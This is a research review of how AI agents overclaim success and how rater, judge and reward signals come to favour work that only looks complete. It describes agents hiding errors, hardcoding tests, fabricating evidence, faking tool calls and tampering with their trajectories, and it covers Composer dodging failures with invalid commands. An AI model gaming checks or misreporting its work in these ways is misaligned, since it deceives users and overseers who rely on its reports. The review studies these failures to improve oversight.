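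Advani also rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, and roughly 20% to 25% of the judges' verdicts flipped. This is the most direct evidence that wording affects verdicts, although Advani calls the test preliminary.

Confident language is only part of the problem, however, because removing it helped the best judge only modestly. That judge scored 58% with the complete trajectory, 64% without the closing message and 61% without any of the agent's own words. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, the best score was 54%. They seemed to treat a long list of actions as a sign of success, without checking whether any of them had changed anything.

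Newer judges with better instructions may do better. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used mainly Claude Opus 4.8 to judge about 3,700 customer-service runs from tau2-bench. The model acted as a supervisor and saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions as well as the conversation. Of the runs it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all runs. When a model played an ordinary shopper and saw only the conversation, 32.7% of the runs it found satisfying had failed.

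The supervisor had different instructions and more evidence, so the comparison can't show which helped. Its AUROC of 73% also isn't directly comparable with Advani's 64%, because the 73% covers all kinds of failure, including those the agent admitted.

### Simple detectors of false success

Advani also trained detectors that count words and pairs of words in a run and learn which ones accompany false success. On tasks not used in training, the main detector scored 83% on tau2-bench, compared with 64% for the best judge. A version for AppWorld used the sequence of actions instead of words and scored 95%. It learned, for example, to treat a run as suspicious if the agent keeps reading data, changes nothing and then says it has finished.

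If people can review only 10% of the runs, they will see 72% of the false successes when those runs are selected using the detector, compared with 13% using the best judge. Advani found that the detector recovered 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the judge when 5%, 10% or 20% of runs were selected for review.

Advani reports that 58% of the judge's flags were correct at the 10% budget, against 50% of the detector's. These figures can't come from the same set of runs, because the detector found more false successes, and with equal numbers of flags it would then have more correct flags too. Calculating from the reported figures, false successes made up about 7% of the detector's sample but about 45% of the judge's. If the judge's sample had also contained 7%, the judge would probably have found about 15% of the false successes, and only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct.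 The detector would still find nearly five times as many false successes at this budget, and its flags would be far more reliable.

The detector needs separate training for each kind of task. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored less than 70%. The rewritten closing messages fooled it about as often as they fooled the judges. An agent trained against such a detector could also learn to avoid the phrases the detector relies on.

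### What is known about human raters

The closest human evidence also comes from GAUGE. Three people rated 150 customer-service conversations on a scale from 1 to 7, and Bodhwani and colleagues count an average of at least 5 as satisfied. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that met this threshold (57.5%), almost the same as the failure rate across all 150 (57.3%). The raters' satisfaction therefore didn't help predict whether the agent had done the job.

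In one conversation, a customer played by a language model asked the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple version. The agent replied "Both modifications have been completed successfully", but it had left one order unchanged. The three raters gave the conversation 5.5 on average. The customer ended the chat satisfied, and the model judge with access to the full record gave it 7 out of 7.

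The instructions told raters to rate the feeling of being served and warned that an agent can feel great to use without solving the problem. Raters saw only the conversation, with no list of the agent's actions. These 23 cases therefore shouldn't be read as rater errors, and the experiment doesn't show whether the raters believed the agent.

High ratings do not always depend on a claim of success. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately handicapped some agents, including one version whose conversations were cut off after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, yet its average human rating of 4.64 was the second highest of 12 versions. Conversations that stop halfway are unlikely to end with a report of success, so the raters were probably responding to the agent's helpful manner.

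In a smaller set of ratings, from mathematics tutoring, people gave 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those (38.7%) contained a wrong answer. One problem asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player, then gave the total as 165 and congratulated the student. Multiplying the tutor's own numbers (11 × 30) gives the right total, 330, but the conversation received 10 out of 10. Bodhwani and colleagues don't give the share of wrong answers among lower-rated conversations, so it isn't clear whether higher ratings went with correct answers.

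There is some direct evidence that confidence sways people. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who found that assertive answers can seem more factual to human raters even when they aren't. But those raters judged written answers, not agents' work. And the web-agent participants who approved wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable were responding to more than the final report.

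None of these studies showed people the same run with two different reports, one confident and one candid. The claim that confident reports sway human raters of long trajectories is therefore inferred, mostly from studies of short answers, satisfaction ratings and model judges. People might resist confident reports better than the judges did, because they can run the code or grow suspicious of an agent that always reports success. They might also do worse, because the judges were given the whole trajectory, while a busy rater may read only the last message.

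### Training agents to report honestly

Preference feedback can teach an agent to admit failure only if raters notice false claims more than half the time, because raters who miss a false claim will prefer the run that appears to work. The programmers who supervised a coding agent noticed 45% of its silent defects, which would not be enough.

Smyth and colleagues describe how OpenAI traced false claims by its model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. This method doesn't depend on graders noticing false claims, because the developer knows in advance that any claim of success on such a task is false.

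OpenAI reported that this reduced the problem in o3, but it does not seem to have solved it in general. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models, released later, explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the user in 93.6%. The corresponding figure for the three Claude models tested was 73%.

That is weak evidence about the training. Smyth and colleagues don't establish whether the GPT-5.6 models went through the same process, and they had no version without it for comparison. Every OverclaimBench task was also possible to complete, and a model that has learned to admit a task is impossible may not have learned to admit it skipped part of a possible one.

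Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for why the behaviour persists. Graders may be unable to tell real completion from claimed completion, so a candid report may score lower than a false one. In that case, graders need better evidence. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, so training never distinguished doing a task from claiming to have done it. The remedy would then be harder tasks, on which the agent sometimes claims work it hasn't done. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

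Getting agents to do more of the work doesn't make their reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to hand parts of the review to other agents. More runs covered every file, but when a run still missed files, the agents hid this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

They recommend evaluating the report's accuracy separately from the task's success. In the leap-year task, a program could check whether the tests ran after the agent's last edit and whether the report gives their result correctly. An agent that admits a failing test would then score well on accuracy. This check requires a trajectory that the agent can't alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found that agents that expected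 the scorer to read their trajectories had tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

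## What does theory predict when raters see only part of the record?

A rater who sees only an agent's final report can prefer a false report to a true one, even with sound judgement, because they have no evidence to tell the two apart. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that, with enough feedback from such raters, training favours whatever looks best to them. If that differs from the best work, the agent makes its work look better than it is or gives up real value to make a good impression.

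### Beliefs about what is hidden

In this model, a *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including every file and every command's output. A run is a sequence of states, and its return, G, is its total reward according to the rater's own values. The agent sees the states, but the rater sees only *observations*, such as the lines in a log. Different runs can produce the same observations.

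The rater forms a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each run that could have produced the observations. They judge the run by its average return under that belief, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. In the leap-year task, suppose a working parser is worth 10 points and a hardcoded date is worth −5. A rater who reads that both tests pass and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hardcoded the date values the run at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points, whether or not the agent did so.

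An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The true objective, J, is the average of G over the runs that a policy produces, and J_obs is the average of G_obs over the same runs.

Feedback optimises J_obs because of how a reward model learns from choices. Lang and colleagues assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula but apply it to the returns they believe the trajectories earned. A developer who thinks the raters saw everything inverts the formula to recover the difference between two scores, which is ln(P / (1 − P)) if A wins a share P of its comparisons with B. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs plus a constant that has no effect on training. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the agent on choices without a separate reward model.

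### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. In the example above, the rater overestimates the hardcoded date by 12 points and underestimates the honest fix by 3.

Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's runs and compare the policy with a reference, usually the truly best policy. They define two failures:

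- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher J_obs than the reference and a higher average overestimation error.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower J than the reference and a lower average underestimation error. The agent corrects an unfairly low impression, but at a real cost.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

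The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. It covers cases where the policy that feedback favours, which is the one that maximises J_obs, is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs. In these cases, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal policy.

The proof is short. For any run, overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G, so the averages for any policy satisfy

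average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The policy that feedback favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must also be larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is called overjustification.

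*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look optimal only if evaluation errors favour it over the best policy by at least the difference in their true returns. If its true return is 3 points lower, raters must overrate it by at least 3 points more than they overrate the best policy.

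However, overrated work doesn't prove that feedback has chosen the wrong policy. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which feedback selects the best action even though raters overrate it. In another, raters could confuse the best action with a terrible one, so feedback selects a poor action that is better than it looks.

### The hidden error message

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and a working CUDA installation earns another 10, while a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can add an option that discards error messages, so a failure leaves no line in the log. The rater dislikes this and would deduct a further r points for a hidden failure.

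If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The table shows what happens if the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, r is 1, and the rater considers the two explanations equally likely.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
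| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

When a log shows only the drivers, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped, which is worth 1 point, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. The rater therefore values the log at the average, −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so the agent gains 2 points from the rater by hiding it. Feedback thus favours hiding errors even though showing them is actually best, a problem called deceptive inflation.

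A more suspicious rater can reverse this. Hiding no longer benefits the agent once the rater's probability of a hidden failure exceeds 5 / (5 + r). This threshold falls as the rater minds concealment more, from 83% when r is 1 to 50% when r is 5.

But suspicion can also cause overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure values that log at −4.4 points. Trying CUDA with errors visible has a higher J_obs, −2.5, so feedback teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, only to show the rater that nothing is hidden.

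In this case, stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while a hidden attempt leaves it only after a failure and otherwise shows a success. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback therefore never selects the truly best policy, however suspicious the raters are, if the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

They also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. With a 50% chance of success, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated rater followed the assumed formula, so the result is not evidence about human raters.

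### The same problem in the leap-year task

For a rater who reads only final reports, "both tests pass" is like the log that shows only the drivers, because an honest fix and a hardcoded date both produce it. An admitted failure is like a visible error. Suppose an honest fix is worth 10 points, a hardcoded date −5, and an admitted failure 0. If the rater gives probability q to a hardcoded date, the report of success has an expected value of 10 − 15q, which is more than an admitted failure if q is below two thirds.

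Raters could correctly estimate how often success reports are false and still reward the hardcoded date. A rater who expected 12% to be false, the estimate for Advani's airline and retail tasks, would value the gamed run's report at 8.2 points, because honest runs produce the same report.

Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which raters can't avoid the problem by choosing differently, and it applies directly to the parser. Suppose the agent can either try to write the full rule, which usually passes both tests but sometimes ends in an admitted failure, or hardcode the date, which always passes. Raters who see only reports cannot prefer one kind of pass to the other. If they prefer passes to failures, hardcoding scores highest because it never fails, and if they prefer failures, failing on purpose scores highest. Trying to write the full rule is the best policy, but it never scores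 higher than both alternatives.

Overjustification could occur if the 2024 test were wrong, for example because it expected 28 February. The best agent would correct the test and explain why. If raters distrust every test edit, their feedback will train the agent to leave the mistake.

### When do comparisons favour gaming?

It is easier to measure how many raters notice gaming than what each of them believes. Suppose again that raters prefer a gamed run to an honest failure unless they notice the gaming. If the detection rate is d, the gamed run wins a share 1 − d of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to these choices learns the gap

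r(gamed run) − r(honest failure) = ln((1 − d) / d)

| Detection rate | Gamed run wins | Reward gap in favour of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.85 |

The 45% row uses the share of silent defects that programmers noticed while supervising a coding agent. The gap there is small, but it can still matter if nothing else in the reward cancels it.

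The break-even point is 50% no matter how harmful the gaming is, because each comparison counts as one vote. In the CUDA example, a stronger dislike of concealment lowers the suspicion needed, since each rater weighs how bad the hidden failure would be. But if most raters have no suspicion at all, how strongly the others object makes no difference.

The arithmetic leaves out several things:

- **Some raters notice the gaming and prefer it anyway**, perhaps because the result is useful. If one in five of those who notice do so, the break-even detection rate rises from 50% to 62.5%.
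- **Detection varies with the kind of gaming.** In the earlier example of obvious and subtle exploits, with detection rates of 80% and 20%, a reward model that can tell them apart learns gaps of −1.39 and +1.39. The overall rate of 50% would suggest no pressure either way.
- **The detection rate can change** as training changes what the agent does.
- **The agent may be able to do the task honestly.** Raters who miss the gaming have no reason to prefer it to an honest fix, so at a detection rate of 30% the fix scores 0.62 higher. Gaming pays mainly on tasks that the agent can't do.

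A reward model trained on these comparisons also has to fit them all at once. If every rater prefers an honest fix to an honest failure, the formula requires an infinite gap between their scores. But the gamed run scores between the two, with a finite gap on each side, and those finite gaps can't add up to an infinite one. The fitted scores therefore depend on how often raters see each kind of pair.

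The theorem also does not cover these calculations, because it assumes a single rater with fixed beliefs and values. Raters judge the same run differently when only some of them see the gaming.

### How raters form beliefs

The theorem doesn't require accurate beliefs, so it also covers a rater who has the whole trajectory but reads only the last message. But it requires the rater to assign probabilities to entire trajectories and average over them, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. They also call it unrealistic to assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They regard that assumption as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

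The problem disappears if the rater knows the agent's policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly about probabilities, because J_obs then equals J. Suppose an agent can fix the parser half the time and hardcodes the date otherwise. It always reports that both tests pass, so a rater who knows its policy values each report at 2.5 points, the policy's true average. An agent that admits its failures would average 5 points, so the rater would prefer it. Paid raters don't have this knowledge, and the policy changes throughout training.

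*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a person's probabilities remain accurate if they know how the environment works, the assistant's starting policy and the rule for updating that policy. This holds even if the assistant blocks some of what the person would otherwise see, although the person becomes less certain. The result does not cover someone who takes observations at face value, such as a person who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and never considers that somebody may have interfered with it.

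Hiding information isn't always deceptive. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that shares a person's goals may do better by withholding information, for example if the person makes more mistakes when shown everything. An agent might reasonably leave routine commands out of its report so that a rater can concentrate on the important ones. By itself, then, a gap in the report is weak evidence of gaming.

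Lang and colleagues don't consider that the agent may shape a rater's beliefs directly by describing what it did. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advised simulated customers. A larger language model played the customers and rated the service. As training progressed, satisfaction rose while the customers' benefit fell, eventually below what they would have got by buying nothing. One chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did.

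Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated raters a likely outcome of the purchase before they gave a rating, and the customers' benefit rose during training instead. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes. For the parser, a similar check would show the rater what happens when someone later uses the code, but it would expose the hardcoded date only if that use included another leap day.

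### What a developer could recover

A developer who knew what raters could not see, and what they believed about it, could interpret their choices better. If raters approve of a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object, the developer can infer that they value grasping and reward actual grasping instead.

Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four versions of their examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the truly best policy. Training that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three of the four, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

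The failure came from the CUDA settings in the table above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the option that hides errors. Raters' choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the raters think each is. A reward model could give a very high score to successes with errors hidden, give the others a score low enough to keep that average the same, and still match every choice. Training on that reward would teach the agent to hide errors, even though the developer had modelled the raters correctly.

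Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the uncertainty about the reward that remains after all the raters' choices are known. In one of their cases, some rewards that fit all the choices lead to a worse policy than ignoring the raters' partial view would. In other cases there is no ambiguity, and small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. In one such example, an agent can prove that it installed a package by turning on detailed logging, which the user doesn't want to read.

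Raters' beliefs are much harder to specify outside such small examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about entire runs with beliefs about features, such as whether the tests pass or whether the parser handles other leap days. A run's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater cares about it. Raters' choices are enough to recover these weights if their beliefs across everything they see cover the combinations of features that can really occur. If raters always assume a parser that passes its tests also handles other leap days, their choices can be used to infer the combined value of the two features but not how much each one matters.

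Li, Liu and colleagues object that methods based on raters' beliefs require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to agents' open-ended work. Lang and Forré propose adapting a large AI model to supply the features instead. The model's features would not have to match the rater's exactly, as long as a linear translation between them fits what the rater believes. They have not tested this theoretical proposal on real feedback.

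## Does training on ratings make wrong work more convincing?

In theory, raters who see only part of the record can favour work that merely looks good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After training, their models gave hardly any more correct answers, but people approved the wrong ones much more often. A later critique found that flaws in the setup probably caused much of the effect on reading questions. Nobody seems to have retested the effect on programs, which are closer to what a coding agent produces.

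### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues used a reward model to train language models, a method developers now usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

They chose two kinds of task with known answers. In one, a version of Llama 2 had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and write an argument for its choice. In the other, a version of Deepseek-Coder wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems, each of which came with 34 tests on average. Both models first learned to imitate existing examples. Wen and colleagues then trained them further with three reward signals:

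- For questions, a *task-specific* reward model learned from people's judgements of whether an answer and its argument were right.
- Also for questions, a *general* reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and pick the better reply.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

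The third signal used no ratings because no dataset of human judgements was large enough to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues used two simple tests in place of a human evaluator. The results of these two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full set of tests had a lower correlation with evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49.

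People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each and the passage on screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They paid more for correct verdicts.

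At 240 words a minute, three minutes is enough to read about a fifth of an average passage.

### Approval, correctness and false approval

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

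Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems the model failed can't explain the increase. People found the new wrong answers to the same problems more convincing than the old ones.

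Before training, evaluators rejected more than half of the wrong work in all three settings, which is above the break-even point for preference feedback given in the previous section. After training, they rejected 52% of the wrong programs, but only 35% and 30% of the wrong answers in the two question-answering settings. The comparison with the break-even point is rough, because evaluators judged one item at a time and Wen and colleagues counted an unsure verdict as a rejection.

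Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. Most evaluators also did worse individually, including 71% and 76% in the two question settings and nine of the ten in programming. The programming evidence is weaker because there were so few evaluators, and the probability of a change that large arising by chance was 4.9%.

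### How wrong programs got past the evaluators

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, many passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the evaluator recognized that the earlier model's program was wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the problem's official tests, but approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

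The model never saw the evaluators' tests, but it had learned to pass simple tests in general, and evaluators with only ten minutes write simple tests. If a developer trained a model on the leap-year parser with the two original tests as the reward, a program that accepts 2024 as a leap year and rejects 2023 would get the full reward. A hurried rater who tried one or two familiar dates would probably see nothing wrong with it.

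The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more branching, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. The reward depended only on whether two tests passed, so it did not encourage clear code. The programs also contained fewer of the slips that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, so the usual checks were less likely to reveal a problem.

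When answering questions, the model invented or selected evidence for wrong answers both before and after training, but evaluators found the evidence it invented after training more persuasive. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model's arguments were often easy to dismiss because they started by defending one choice and ended by defending the other.

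Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code on a cue, but they did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Perhaps the RLHF-trained model had no hidden aim to detect and had only learned a style of program that passes simple tests, without representing its programs as wrong.

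### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards given only for choosing the correct answer to a question or writing a program that passed every test. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 items.

Correctness rose, and the false approval rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. When judging programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' actual correctness more closely. When judging answers to questions, they said they were unsure more often, because the reward covered only the choice of answer and the arguments stayed unconvincing.

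Both versions of the program training used *outcome-based feedback*, which judges the result and ignores how the system produced it, but they differed in how many tests a program had to pass. Training against the full set taught the model to write better programs, while training against two easy tests taught it to pass easy tests. The hurried evaluators were also an easy check. This suggests that the quality of the check matters more than whether a person or a program does the checking.

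A developer who used human approval to choose between the resulting models could easily choose the wrong one. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points for the models that had not become more accurate, but rose only slightly or fell for those that had.

Strong outcome checks also miss copied answers, because a copied answer is still correct. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports that its model retrieved the finished solution in 4.3% of training runs. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, and more tests would not have caught the copying.

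### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. Their main objections concern the questions:

- The reward models never saw the passage. They scored an argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but not truth.
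- The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, cut to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and for 86% to 88% of them it answered no.

In their own runs of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. If a model can't know the answer and the judge can't check it, training can improve little except the model's argument.

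Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the simulated part of the original result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. When they trained it with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

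Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but left the passages out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing passages therefore explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but they can't fully explain the original pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that the result is fragile, since changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it.

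Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, because people who evaluate a model's work also have limited information. That is a fair defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, since a rater who reads only an agent's final report is in much the same position. It doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model being trained, because a coding agent can open the files it needs. The paper also presents its training as standard practice, without explaining either restriction. An appendix table lists both models' inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily take the omissions for abbreviations.

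Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose when they rewarded true correctness, which is hard to reconcile with the critique. If the model could rarely see the relevant part of the passage, it should have had great difficulty improving on the questions. The model may have picked up cues from the wording of the answers, or the improvement may have come mostly from the programming tasks.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their critique doesn't show that training leaves people's judgement intact. Their trained model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and those answers might have been more persuasive than before. But even if the false approval rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, approved wrong answers would have fallen from about 24% to about 20% of all answers, because the trained model gave fewer wrong answers. Learning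 to persuade raises a model's reward less when the model can also learn to do the task.

The program experiment has milder problems. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would partly explain why evaluators found it hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model, and they did not test the task-specific reward on questions, which has the same missing passage. They have therefore not refuted the rise in false approval on programs, but that result comes from one model, ten evaluators and a reward that only imitated human judgement.

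### Weak and strong tests in later work

A larger comparison of weak and strong tests had a more reassuring result. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming problems. In one version, the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and in the other from about a hundred generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang recorded the main predictions before running the experiment.

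The weak tests did reward wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger set of tests rejected and confirmed that 48% had real bugs. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%. Like the Pong rater's preference, these errors don't average out, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time it appears.

However, the damage was small. On unseen problems, the model trained on strong tests was only 0.2 percentage points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, even when Zhang doubled its length. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training probably selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

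This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which wrong programs passed simple tests far more often after training. Zhang's problems were short and basic, which may explain the difference, since a model that can solve a problem is less likely to produce a program that only passes the tests. Wen and colleagues also picked the two easiest tests out of an average of 34, which made it much easier for wrong programs to pass. Zhang's study had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining bugs became harder for people to see.

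Zhang warns against extending the result to larger models or longer training, and cites research in which exploitation grew during training and the gap between visible checks and real quality widened as programs got larger. Agents work on large programs, so their work is closer to those cases than to Zhang's.

When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, the results depended on how strong the AI judge was. Some judges read the code and looked at screenshots. Models trained on their scores wrote longer and longer code, which raised the scores without improving the pages. Another judge clicked through each page and scored what happened. Models trained with this judge kept their code about the same length and did better on test tasks. The team also noticed that human evaluators tended to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work, and that they did this less often when given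 a detailed checklist.

### Training on approval from users

Wen and colleagues used paid raters, but companies also train models on feedback from their own users. Chandna and colleagues accept that models trained on user feedback have misled people in real products. Their only doubt is whether Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment shows that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements has the same effect.

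*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a chatbot before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. When tested on advising shoppers, the chatbot also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression. The study does not show how many users the chatbot misled.

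A related problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how bias in preference data passes to the reward model and then to the trained model's behaviour. For live products, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Han and colleagues that learned to predict whether a user would react positively. The system brought a measurable gain but also created pressure towards reward hacking, which the developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes* instead proposes predicting several user behaviours separately, so that developers can see which ones a model has learned to exploit.

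The clearest example involving an agent is Cursor, which trains its coding agent, Composer, on signals from its users. According to the developer news site daily.dev, Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours, and this training made users 2.28% more likely to keep the agent's edits and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor used to discard training examples in which the agent gave a tool an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written.

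Neither trick made wrong work more convincing. Both exploited gaps in what the reward covered, and a developer could find them by noticing that broken commands or questions had become more common. A wrong patch that users like is harder to find because it would look like a success in Cursor's data. The preference training on user replies in *The Verification Horizon* may have a similar gap in coverage. It ignores neutral replies, so an agent could avoid criticism by steering users towards them. The Qwen Team does not report that this happened.

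### From single answers to agent runs

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with agents that work through hundreds of steps, by showing people runs from before and after training and measuring how many wrong ones they approve. Any prediction is a guess based on how the two settings differ.

Current agents are far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter models. They can do more tasks honestly, which reduces the benefit of persuasion, but they are probably also better at making work look finished on the tasks they still can't do. The evaluators in 2024 could read a whole program and run it within ten minutes. A rater with ten minutes for a long trajectory has to rely on a summary, usually written by the agent, so false claims of success are harder to catch.

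Agents may be easier to judge in other respects, because a trajectory holds evidence that finished code doesn't. The 2024 evaluators also gave only one verdict per item, and Wen and colleagues note that other forms of feedback might be more robust.

The best evidence on agents concerns automatic checks. The Qwen Team trained a coding agent on test results and evaluated it on three versions of SWE-bench, using a monitor to search each run for shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. The agent passed the tests in about 69% of all runs, made up of 29% where the monitor flagged a shortcut and 40% where it didn't. Late in training, the share of runs that passed without a flagged shortcut fell sharply while the overall pass rate could stay high, so a developer who watched only the pass rate could miss the decline.

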